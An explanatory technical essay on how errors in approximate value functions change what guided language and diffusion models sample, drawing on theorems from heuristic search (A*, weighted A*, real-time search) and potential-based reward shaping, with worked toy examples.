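# How approximate value functions change what a guided model optimizes

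## Value functions, guidance and the intended result

A generative model learns from examples, such as texts or images, and produces new ones like them. Users often also want the output to meet a specific goal, such as a proof that is correct, an image that matches its caption, or a protein that binds to a given molecule. Guidance is a way to pursue such goals without retraining the model. As the model builds its output in steps, a value function estimates how well each unfinished version will turn out, and guidance makes the model more likely to choose steps with higher estimates. The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward.

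In practice, the estimates that steer a model are always somewhat wrong. These errors might make the model reach the same result more slowly, or they might lead it to a different result. To determine which, we first need to know what result perfect estimates would give.

### The target distribution

The trained model before any steering is the base model, and p(y) is the probability that it produces the output y. The outcome reward r(y) is the score of the finished output: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, say, or a rating from a network that has learned human preferences. Maximizing the reward alone is a poor goal, since the top-scoring output may look nothing like natural text or a real image. The usual goal subtracts a charge for moving away from the base model. For any distribution q over outputs, the KL-regularized objective is

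J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the expected reward under q. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q(y)/p(y)), which is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the base model.

One distribution maximizes this objective, the target distribution:

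p\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Writing out KL(q ‖ p\*) and rearranging turns the objective into

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when q = p\*. A sampler that produces q instead of p\* therefore falls short of the maximum objective by exactly β · KL(q ‖ p\*). Control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers derived the exponential form between 2005 and 2010, and according to Dymetman, people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

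Suppose a base model gives a dull output with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The exponential factors are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, so the weights are 0.8 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The objective is 0.41 at this distribution and 0.20 for the unchanged base model. Always producing the good output scores 0.195, because the KL penalty slightly exceeds the gain in reward. A smaller β would move the target toward the good output, which has a probability above 99.9% at β = 0.1, and a larger β would keep the target closer to the base model.

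The target depends on how closeness to the base model is measured, and Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that no measure is canonical. The Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move, leads to a different optimum from KL. In their example, the base distribution has two equal humps, at −2 and 2, and the reward falls with the squared distance from 2. The KL target leaves the humps roughly in place and shifts weight to the right-hand one. The Wasserstein optimum moves every point halfway toward 2, so the left hump ends up around 0, where the base model rarely produces samples. KL is the standard choice for both language and diffusion models, and under KL a guided model reaches the intended result when it samples from p\*.

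Errors in the value function can spoil the result even when the reward is exactly what people want. A flawed reward is a separate problem, because even perfect guidance would then steer the model toward the wrong result.

### How language models and diffusion models generate

A language model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampler draws one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An unfinished output is a prefix of the final text, because ordinary generation never revises earlier tokens. A step can also be longer than a token. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes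 token-level steps, where the model supplies the exact probability of every option, from sentence-level steps, where a program can usually only draw some candidates and compare them.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. During training, a program adds increasing amounts of noise to real examples, and a network learns to predict the clean example from the noisy one. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes each generation step as drawing the next image from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose centre mixes the current noisy image with the network's prediction of the clean one. An unfinished output is a complete image under partial noise, and later steps can still change any part of it. Flow models, which are closely related, follow a smooth path from noise to image and need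 no fresh noise on the way.

### The soft value and exact guidance

Both processes pass through a chain of unfinished states. The soft value of a state s is

V(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β) | s],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model could complete s. Because the exponential sits inside the average, a rare but excellent completion counts for more than it would in the average value, the plain mean reward over the same completions. As *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, the soft value approaches that mean when β is large and the best achievable reward when β is near zero. For a finished output the soft value is simply the reward. At the very start it equals β log Z, the highest score that any distribution can reach on the objective.

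Exact guidance chooses each next piece a with probability

p(a | s) · exp(V(s, a)/β) / exp(V(s)/β).

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, since exp(V(s)/β) is the average of exp(V/β) over the base model's possible next steps. (This relation between a state's value and those of its successors is the soft Bellman equation.) The rule samples the target because, when the step probabilities are multiplied along a whole output, each denominator cancels the exponential factor from the step before. This leaves p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = exp(V(start)/β). Uehara and colleagues state the result for diffusion models, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states it for language models.

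The earlier example can be extended to two steps. The base model first writes *a* or *b* with equal probability. It then produces a good output with probability 0.4 after *a* and never after *b*, so the overall probability of a good output is still 0.2. The soft value of *a* is 0.5 · log(0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 7.39) ≈ 0.63, and that of *b* is 0. The factors exp(V/β) are 3.56 and 1, so exact guidance writes *a* with probability 3.56/4.56 = 0.78. After *a*, the same rule picks the good ending with probability 2.96/3.56 = 0.83. The product is 0.65, which matches the target distribution.

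### Why exact values are rare, and what replaces them

The toy case has three completed outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write has about 10^94 possible completions, and the soft value is an average over all of them. There is no general shortcut for computing it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love", which is already intractable for this kind of model. For diffusion models, the soft value is likewise an average over every clean image that a noisy one could become.

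The difficulty of sampling the target depends on the reward. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that a program can sample the target efficiently when the reward is linear in the output, because running the base network on a shifted noisy input gives the exact guidance. Sampling is too hard in the worst case when the reward penalizes the square of even one weighted sum of the coordinates. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of integers splits into two groups with equal sums. The base model attaches a random plus or minus sign to each integer, and the reward penalizes the square of the signed total so heavily that equal splits, if any exist, make up over 99% of the target distribution. A fast sampler for all such rewards would therefore solve the partition problem, for which computer scientists expect no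 fast algorithm. The proof relies on enormous coefficients, so sampling may still be manageable for rewards of the same form with smaller coefficients.

Guided systems therefore use an approximate value, V̂. The most principled way to get one is regression. A program collects unfinished outputs, lets the base model complete them, scores the results, and trains a network to predict exp(r/β) from the unfinished output alone. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this converges to the exact answer. In practice, according to Rohatgi and colleagues, the network may be unable to represent the true function, training may stop short of the optimum, and there may be too few samples. Some systems also regress on a different quantity, the average value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), an early method for steering text token by token, defines its value function this way.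 *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) does the same for images because it made training more stable. According to the expansion in *VaLoP* (2026), the average value differs from the exact value by roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

Applying an existing reward model to the fragment takes less computation. Reward models for images are designed for clean pictures, so the program scores the diffusion network's current guess at the clean image. That guess is an average over everything the image might become. If the final picture could show a dog on the left or a dog on the right, the early average is a blur with no clear dog, and its score is a poor guide to the reward of either outcome. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes the resulting bias as substantial at high noise levels. Completing the image several times and averaging the scores avoids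 the blur, but it multiplies the computation at every step. Programs therefore often use very few completions, and Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, trace a systematic distortion of the result to such plug-in estimates.

As value functions for text, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, mention process reward models (networks trained to score partial solutions), a language model acting as judge, and the base model's own log-probabilities. Progress scores written by hand are cruder, as is blocking every token that would break a format rule, a common practice that Rohatgi and colleagues interpret as guidance with a weak value function. Blocking in effect separates prefixes that can still be completed in the required format from those that can't, but it doesn't measure how likely a prefix that can be completed is to end well.

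### Three effects of an error

Suppose the estimate for *a* in the two-step example is 0 instead of 0.63, while the scores of finished outputs are correct. Guidance then gives *a* and *b* equal weight. The model writes *a* half the time and then completes the good output with probability 0.83, so the good output appears in 42% of runs instead of 65%. No number of runs corrects this error, because every run draws from the same wrong distribution.

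A check at the end can correct for the faulty guidance. The program can compute each finished output's base probability, reward and probability under that guidance. From these it can calculate that outputs starting with *b* are 3.56 times too common relative to those starting with *a*. It therefore keeps every output that starts with *a*, keeps one that starts with *b* with probability 0.28, and starts afresh after each discard. The outputs it keeps follow the target exactly. The wrong estimate affects only the number of drafts needed, which is about 1.56 per output instead of one.

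If the number of drafts is limited, the error affects the result again. When the program must return its second draft whatever it is, the good output appears about 56% of the time. With a limit of three drafts the figure is 62%, and it climbs toward 65% as the limit rises. The estimate and the correction are the same as before, so the error changes the result here only because computation is limited. Since real systems nearly always run with limited computation, this is probably the case that matters most often once a correction is in place.

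Published theorems describe all three situations. Zhu and Lu show that step-by-step guidance without correction cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the value function is perfect. For sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many partial outputs in parallel and reweights them along the way, Golowich, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the target that shrinks as the number of partial outputs grows. In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) show how the number of queries to the value function depends on its accuracy. With exact values, sampling a sequence of n tokens takes about n queries. When exp(V̂/β) is only within a constant factor of its true value, known algorithms still get arbitrarily close to the target with about n² queries, and no algorithm that relies on those queries alone can do substantially better. Ignoring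 constants and logarithms, a 1,000-token text then takes a million queries instead of a thousand.

The effect of unlimited computation depends on how a method uses it. In the diffusion setting of Dandapanthula and Boffi, taking ever finer steps removes the random error of a plug-in estimate but leaves its bias. Sampling more completions at each step shrinks the bias, but only slowly. Changing the guidance itself can do better. In their simplest case, which has a round, bell-shaped base distribution and a quadratic reward, weakening the pull of the reward by the right amount at each step removes the bias without extra computation.

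The corrected samplers also need a correct score for the finished output. In the toy example, the final check works because the program uses the true rewards there, regardless of its earlier estimates for *a*. Rohatgi and colleagues find the same requirement for their method, which occasionally deletes tokens and tries again. It converges to the target despite errors of fixed size in the intermediate values if it has the exact outcome reward, but convergence is impossible without that reward.

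## Theorems from heuristic search

Researchers in heuristic search have studied wrong estimates since the 1960s, on problems where the right answer is clearly defined as the lowest-cost route from a start to a goal. Here an unfinished output is a partial route, and the value function is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. Since low cost is good, a heuristic that is too low corresponds to a value that is too high. Underestimates of cost never prevent A\*, the best-known search algorithm, from finding a lowest-cost route, but overestimates can.

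### How A\* works

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A\* with the example of cities joined by roads. For each city n that the search has reached, A\* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimated cost from n to the goal. On a road map, h could be the straight-line distance. A\* keeps a frontier of cities that it has reached but not yet expanded. It repeatedly picks the frontier city with the lowest f and expands it, which means following every road out of it and computing f for the cities at the other end. If this turns up a cheaper route to a city that A\* has already expanded, that city goes back on the frontier. The search stops when A\* picks the goal itself. Merely reaching the goal is not enough, because a cheaper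 route might still run through the frontier.

In a graph with four one-way edges, the start S leads to A at cost 1 and to B at cost 2, and both A and B lead to the goal G at cost 3. The route through A costs 4 and the route through B costs 5. With exact estimates, h is 3 at both A and B, so f(A) = 4 and f(B) = 5. A\* expands A, then selects G with f = 4 and stops without expanding B. With estimates of zero, f(A) = 1 and f(B) = 2, so A\* expands both before it selects G. It still returns the route of cost 4.

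Now let h(A) be 5 and h(B) be 1. Then f(A) = 6 and f(B) = 3, so A\* expands B first and reaches G with f = 5. Since 5 is less than 6, it picks G and returns the route of cost 5. A\* never expanded A because the estimate there was too high.

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Hart and colleagues prove that A\* with an admissible heuristic returns a cheapest route, provided that a route exists and every edge costs at least some fixed positive amount. For any cheapest route, until A\* picks the goal, the frontier contains a city n on that route whose g(n) is already as low as possible. At first that city is the start. When A\* expands it, the next city on the route gets its lowest possible g and either is on the frontier or has already been expanded at that cost. If it has already been expanded, the same reasoning applies to the city after it. Because h is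 admissible, f(n) is at most the cost of the cheapest route. A\* therefore can't pick the goal at a higher cost, because n would have a lower f and A\* would pick n first.

Errors in an admissible heuristic therefore lead only to extra expansions. *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (Dechter and Pearl, 1985) states that A\* eventually expands every frontier node whose f is below the optimal cost. This is why it expands B when the estimates are zero but not when they are exact. *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* (Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, 2014) describes graphs, due to Martelli, on which an admissible heuristic makes the number of expansions grow exponentially with the number of nodes. A program with a deadline might then return no solution.

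### How much an overestimate can cost

Dechter and Pearl also prove an upper bound on the cost of the path A\* returns, for any heuristic that is zero at the goal. Each route from start to goal has a highest f, and the bound is the lowest of these maxima. It holds because the frontier always contains a node with f no higher than the bound. In the failed run, the highest f is 6 on the route through A and 5 on the route through B, so the bound is 5, which is the cost of the path A\* returned.

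Two simpler bounds follow from applying this ceiling to a cheapest route:

- If h is at most d too high, f along the cheapest route is at most the optimal cost plus d. A\* therefore returns a route that costs at most d more than the optimum. In the failed run d is 2, and the loss is 1.
- If h is an admissible heuristic multiplied by a number w of at least 1, f along the cheapest route is at most w times the optimal cost. The returned route then costs at most w times the optimum.

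In 1970, Pohl proposed multiplying the heuristic by a weight to save time. This method is now called weighted A\*. Hansen and Zhou (2011) write in *Anytime Heuristic Search* that it usually finds a route much faster because the weight makes nodes near the goal look more attractive. The route's actual cost can be far below the bound. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, any weight below 4/3 leaves the four-edge answer unchanged. A weight of 10 gives a route of cost 5, although the bound would allow 40.

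Where the overestimate occurs also matters. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that only overestimates on a cheapest route count towards the additive bound. If h(A) is exact, h(B) could be 1,000 without changing the answer. Small overestimates at A are also harmless. If h(A) is 3.9, f(A) is 4.9, so A\* still expands A before it can return the route of cost 5. More generally, an overestimate smaller than the gap between the cheapest and second-cheapest cost cannot change the cost of the result. When all costs are whole numbers, any overestimate below 1 is safe.

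These bounds assume that A\* puts an expanded node back on the frontier when it finds a cheaper route to it. Programs often skip this step to save time, and then even an admissible heuristic can lead to a path that isn't the cheapest. Suppose S leads to Y directly at cost 3 or through X at a total cost of 2, and Y leads to the goal at cost 3. If h(X) is 4, the exact cost from X to the goal, and h(Y) is 0, the search reaches Y by the direct edge and expands it before X. If it doesn't expand Y again after finding the cheaper route, it returns a path of cost 6 instead of 5.

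Valenzano and colleagues bound this loss by adding up the inconsistency along a cheapest route. For an edge from p to c, the inconsistency is

max(h(p) − h(c) − cost(p, c), 0).

This is a one-sided Bellman error, a mismatch between a node's estimate and the one its successor implies. In the example, the error is 3 on the edge from X to Y, while the actual loss is 1. Avoiding repeat expansions can save enough time to justify such a loss. On 35,360 pathfinding problems, weighted A\* with a weight of 10 made 3.28 times as many expansions as plain A\*, and 91% of them were repeats. When Valenzano and colleagues ruled out repeats, it made only 0.30 times as many expansions as plain A\*.

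### Estimates from neural networks

Admissible heuristics traditionally come from a simplified version of the problem, as the straight-line distance does. A network trained to predict remaining cost may overestimate it, since ordinary training penalizes overestimates no more than underestimates. Futuhi and Sturtevant measured this effect on a table of exact distances for a simplified Rubik's Cube, in which only seven of the edge pieces matter. A network with a standard loss overestimated the distance for 1.4% of positions. A loss designed to discourage overestimates cut this to 0.002%, but it also lowered the average estimate from 8.44 moves to 7.45, against 8.51 in the table. A conventionally compressed table of about the same size never overestimated, but its average was only 6.83. Of these three approximations, those that overestimated less often also gave lower estimates on average, which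 usually means the search expands more nodes.

Another remedy is to subtract the largest overestimate from every prediction. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, proves that this restores admissibility but notes that nobody can compute the largest overestimate over all the states of a large puzzle. Sahay therefore estimates it from a sample of scrambled puzzles, using the number of scrambling moves in place of the true distance. Sahay calls the resulting margin conservative, but it can be too small because a scramble can use more moves than the shortest solution. If ten random moves leave a puzzle six moves from solved and the network predicts nine, the method records no overestimate, although the true one is three. The tests found no violations of admissibility, and on a 2×2 Rubik's Cube the search expanded up to 83% fewer states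 than it did with estimates of zero. These results are encouraging for small puzzles, but they don't prove that the returned solutions will always be optimal.

### Searching on after the first answer

A search that uses an inadmissible heuristic can still find an optimal route if it continues after finding its first complete route. Hansen and Zhou credit Harris (1974) with suggesting this. They use two estimates. The inadmissible one decides which node to expand next. The admissible one gives a lower bound on the cost of completing each partial route, and the program discards a partial route only if, given this bound, it can't beat the best complete route found so far. When no partial routes are left, the best complete route is optimal. Hansen and Zhou prove that the search always reaches this point under assumptions similar to those for A\*.

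In the failed run, the first answer costs 5 and A is still on the frontier with g(A) = 1. Zero is an admissible estimate of the remaining cost, so a route through A might cost as little as 1. The program expands A and finds the route of cost 4. If it had also used the faulty h(A) = 5 for this test, it would have discarded A, because 1 + 5 is more than 5. The correction therefore depends on a reliable lower bound, much as the corrected samplers depend on a correct score for the finished output. Zero is always a valid bound when no cost is negative, but a tighter bound lets the program stop sooner.

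A user who stops early still learns how much better the optimum could be. After the first answer, the lower bound is 1, so the optimum could be better by at most 4. With the exact estimate for A, the lower bound is 4, so the optimum could be better by at most 1.

### Greedy and beam search

Greedy best-first search picks the node with the lowest h and ignores the weight of the path so far. It stops at the first goal it picks, without checking whether another path has a lower total weight. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, both admissible, greedy search goes through B and returns a path of weight 5. If the edge from B to the goal had weight 1,000, the estimates would still be admissible, but greedy search would return a path of weight 1,002, while A\* would return one of weight 4.

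At each depth, beam search keeps a fixed number of partial routes, called the width, and permanently drops the rest. Programs that generate text with language models also use it, scoring partial texts instead of routes. Even when the ranking includes the cost so far, the estimate can determine which routes the search keeps. The table compares the methods on the four-edge graph, with a beam of width one that ranks nodes by f.

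| h(A) | h(B) | Nodes A\* expands after S | A\* returns | Greedy search returns | Beam search returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | A | 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | A, B | 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | B, A | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, the only error is an underestimate at B. Because of it, A\* expands one extra node, while beam search discards A and loses the best route. Continuing the search can't recover that route. The program would have to start again with a wider beam, and a width of two is enough here. Greedy search can go wrong even with exact estimates, because A and B are equally far from the goal and it ignores how far each is from the start.

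### Estimates that change with experience

So far the estimates have stayed fixed during the search. *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1988) presents learning real-time A\*, which overwrites them. It is for agents that must move before they can plan a whole route. At each node, the agent adds the cost of each outgoing edge to the estimate at the other end. It stores the lowest total as the current node's new estimate and moves to the node that gave it. The stored estimates carry over to the next trial.

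The agent starts with estimates of zero on the four-edge graph. In the first trial, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the agent goes through A and raises h(A) to 3. In the second trial, A scores 4 and B still scores 2, so the agent takes the route through B, which has length 5, and raises h(B) to 3. In the third trial, A scores 4 and B scores 5, so the agent takes the shortest route, through A, and it does so in every later trial. The wrong starting estimates therefore caused one poor trial.

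Korf proves that if the starting estimates are never too high, repeated trials make them exact along every cheapest route from the possible starting points. The proof assumes random tie-breaking and random starting points. Updates never make these estimates too high, and the agent eventually visits any state on a cheapest route whose estimate is wrong and corrects it. The argument fails if starting estimates are too high. If h(A) starts at 5 and h(B) at 1, A scores 6 and B never scores more than 5, so the agent always goes through B and never corrects its estimate for A. Starting values in reinforcement learning can have similar effects.

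### Random outcomes and target distributions

All these proofs apply to problems where each move leads to a known next state and the aim is to find a single lowest-cost route. Dechter and Pearl analyse random edge costs, and show that on large random trees of a certain kind an inadmissible heuristic almost always leads A\* to a nearly optimal route. But those costs are fixed before the search begins. A base model completes the same prefix in different ways on different runs, and the soft value averages over all these completions. One good completion therefore reveals little about the soft value, whereas the true remaining cost in A\* depends only on the best completion, so a single low-cost route is enough to show that it is low.

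Fewer heuristic errors are also harmless when the goal is to match a target distribution. Suppose a base model chooses A or B with equal probability, the reward is minus the total cost, and β is 1. The target gives the cheapest route, which goes through A, a probability of 0.73. If h(A) is 3.5 instead of 3, A\* still returns this route, but step-by-step guidance takes it with probability 0.62. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, the heuristic is admissible and A\* again returns the cheapest route, but step-by-step guidance takes it with probability only 0.27.

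## Theorems on reward shaping and starting values

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives at a next state s′, which may be partly random. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest average return that any policy can reach from s, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest average return after taking action a there. (When the objective includes a KL penalty, the soft value takes the place of V\*.)

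A designer with a rough estimate of V\* can add it to the reward, give it to the agent as a starting guess, or use it in place of rewards in the distant future. However wrong the estimate is, using it as a starting guess or adding it as a bonus of a particular form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but replacing real rewards with it can change the optimal policy.

### Adding a potential to the reward

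Many tasks pay a reward only at the goal, which an untrained agent may take a very long time to find. Reward shaping adds a bonus F for the steps in between. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and define the bonus as

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

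[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent did. The same holds for an episode that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

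Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on this theorem, goes through a proof for individual actions. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)], where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

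This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so the shaped Q-values are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change.

In the four-edge graph from heuristic search, the route through A costs 1 + 3 and the route through B costs 2 + 3. The reward is minus the cost, and γ is 1. The estimates that made A\* return the wrong route become the potentials Φ(A) = −5 and Φ(B) = −1, with zero at S and at the goal. The shaped rewards through A are −1 − 5 = −6 and −3 + 5 = 2, for a total of −4. Through B they are −2 − 1 = −3 and −3 + 1 = −2, for a total of −5. These are the same as the totals without shaping, so the route through A is still optimal.

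### Bonuses that an agent can collect in a loop

Other bonuses can change the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that their first version paid a bonus for progress towards the goal and had no penalty for losing ground. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

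Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states on which each step has a reward of -1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then gain 1 in total, so an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2, as it would without any bonus.

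In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a similar one-sided bonus on small grid mazes, which rewarded every increase in potential without penalizing decreases. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells yields a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus.

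Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task, because any other bonus may make a suboptimal policy look optimal. Suppose the agent in the four-edge graph receives 0.5 for visiting B and never loses it later. The agent still chooses the route through A, which leads by 1. If A led by only 0.3, the same bonus would make the agent choose B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

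### The effect on the target distribution

A guided language model should sample from the target distribution, which is a stricter requirement than finding one best output. Shaping leaves this target unchanged too if Φ is zero for all finished texts. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so each action leads to a known next state, and γ is 1. The shaped reward of a finished text y is r(y) + Φ(y) − Φ(start). When Φ(y) is zero, shaping multiplies every weight p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) and Z by the same factor, exp(−Φ(start)/β), so the probabilities do not change.

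When next states are random, a policy controls its actions but not where they lead, so in general it can't produce the distribution p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Shaping still doesn't change the optimal policy. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for objectives that penalize departures from a prior policy, which corresponds to the base model.

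On the four-edge graph with β = 1 and equal base probabilities, potentials of −5 and −1 leave the target probability of the route through A at 0.73. Step-by-step guidance that uses the same two numbers as approximate values takes A with probability 0.05. Shaping subtracts 5 from the agent's reward on the way into A and adds it back on the way out. Guidance chooses at S based only on the subtraction, and only one edge leaves A, so no later choice can offset the error.

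### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The expression in brackets is the Bellman error on that step, and the learning rate α sets how much of it the algorithm corrects.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a shaped learner with an unshaped one. The shaped learner starts from some table Q₀ and receives the potential-based bonus. The unshaped learner starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the real rewards. At the start, its table is higher by exactly Φ(s) in every state. Suppose this is still true after some number of steps, and write Q for the shaped learner's table. On the next step the shaped learner's error is

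r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the unshaped learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s′) is the same for all next actions, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount, so the gap is still Φ(s) after this update and, by induction, after every later one.

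On the four-edge graph, with α = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, the shaped learner receives −3 + 5 = 2 for the step from A to the goal and raises its estimate from 0 to 1. The unshaped learner starts at −5, receives −3, and also moves up by 1, to −4, so its estimate is still 5 below the shaped learner's.

The proof assumes that both learners have the same experiences. Apart from chance, they do if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in that state equally. Wiewiora notes that this covers nearly all the usual rules, including greedy choice, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and ε-greedy choice, which occasionally takes a random action instead. The proof also requires a table that stores each Q-value separately. In a neural network, updating the estimates for one state changes those for others, so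 the equivalence may not hold. Finally, the proof requires a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a potential that changes during training can still preserve the optimal policy, but is no longer equivalent to a simple change of starting values.

Under these conditions, a mistake in the potential is no worse than a mistake in the starting values. The agent can correct it as long as it keeps having the relevant experience.

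### The potential of the last state

Telescoping leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which can change the optimal policy if it isn't zero. Suppose an agent can end an episode with a reward of 1 or a reward of 0, and γ is 1. If the first end state has potential 0 and the second has potential 2, the totals become 1 and 2, minus the same starting potential, so the optimal policy now chooses the ending with a reward of 0.

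Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with rewards of 100 and 0 and final potentials of 10 and 1,000, respectively, where shaping reverses the choice for any γ above 10/99. Cancelling the bonus on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials one step earlier can differ in the same way. The potential itself has to be zero wherever an episode stops, and Grześ applies this to episodes cut off by a time limit too. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

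For a generative model, a potential left on finished outputs changes the target to p(y) · exp((r(y) + Φ(y))/β), normalized. The estimate has then become part of the outcome reward, and even perfect sampling would reproduce its errors. The corrected samplers described earlier need an exact score for the finished output for the same reason. (Telescoping also explains why intermediate estimates can cancel out of particle weights.)

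### Learners that miss the unchanged optimum

The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns which policy is best, but a learner may still fail to find that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes taking potentials from a language model's judgements and notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

The simplest failure involves a greedy learner that never explores. Suppose two slot-machine arms always pay 0.5 and 1, and the learner's estimates for them start at 0.6 and 0.2. The learner pulls the worse arm, and its estimate sinks towards 0.5 but never below 0.2, so the learner never tries the better arm. If the better arm's estimate had started at 0.55, the learner would have tried it once the other estimate fell below that. The better arm's starting estimate can therefore be far below its true payoff of 1, as long as it exceeds the 0.5 that the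 worse arm pays.

A potential can cause the same problem. On the four-edge graph, a greedy Q-learner with α = 1 and starting values of −5 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S settles on the route through B, as Korf's agent did with the same estimates. Occasional random moves through A would correct the error.

On larger problems, random moves may take too long to reach a goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find one. If the starting values are too high and the steps are deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because trying an action lowers its estimated value and makes the agent more likely to choose actions it hasn't tried.

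Even an exact potential can fail to help if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. If Φ = V\*, the shaped reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for all others, so an agent should in principle need to look only one step ahead. Müller and Kudenko ran Q-learning with this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the initial Q-values. With an initial value of 1, the agent has to try every action, possibly many times, before it can recognize the best. With −1, any action it tries early, even a bad one, soon looks better than the untried ones. Neither version converged within 100,000 training steps. Starting at zero worked quickly but left the agent's performance unsteady for a while, and starting slightly below zero also removed the unsteadiness.

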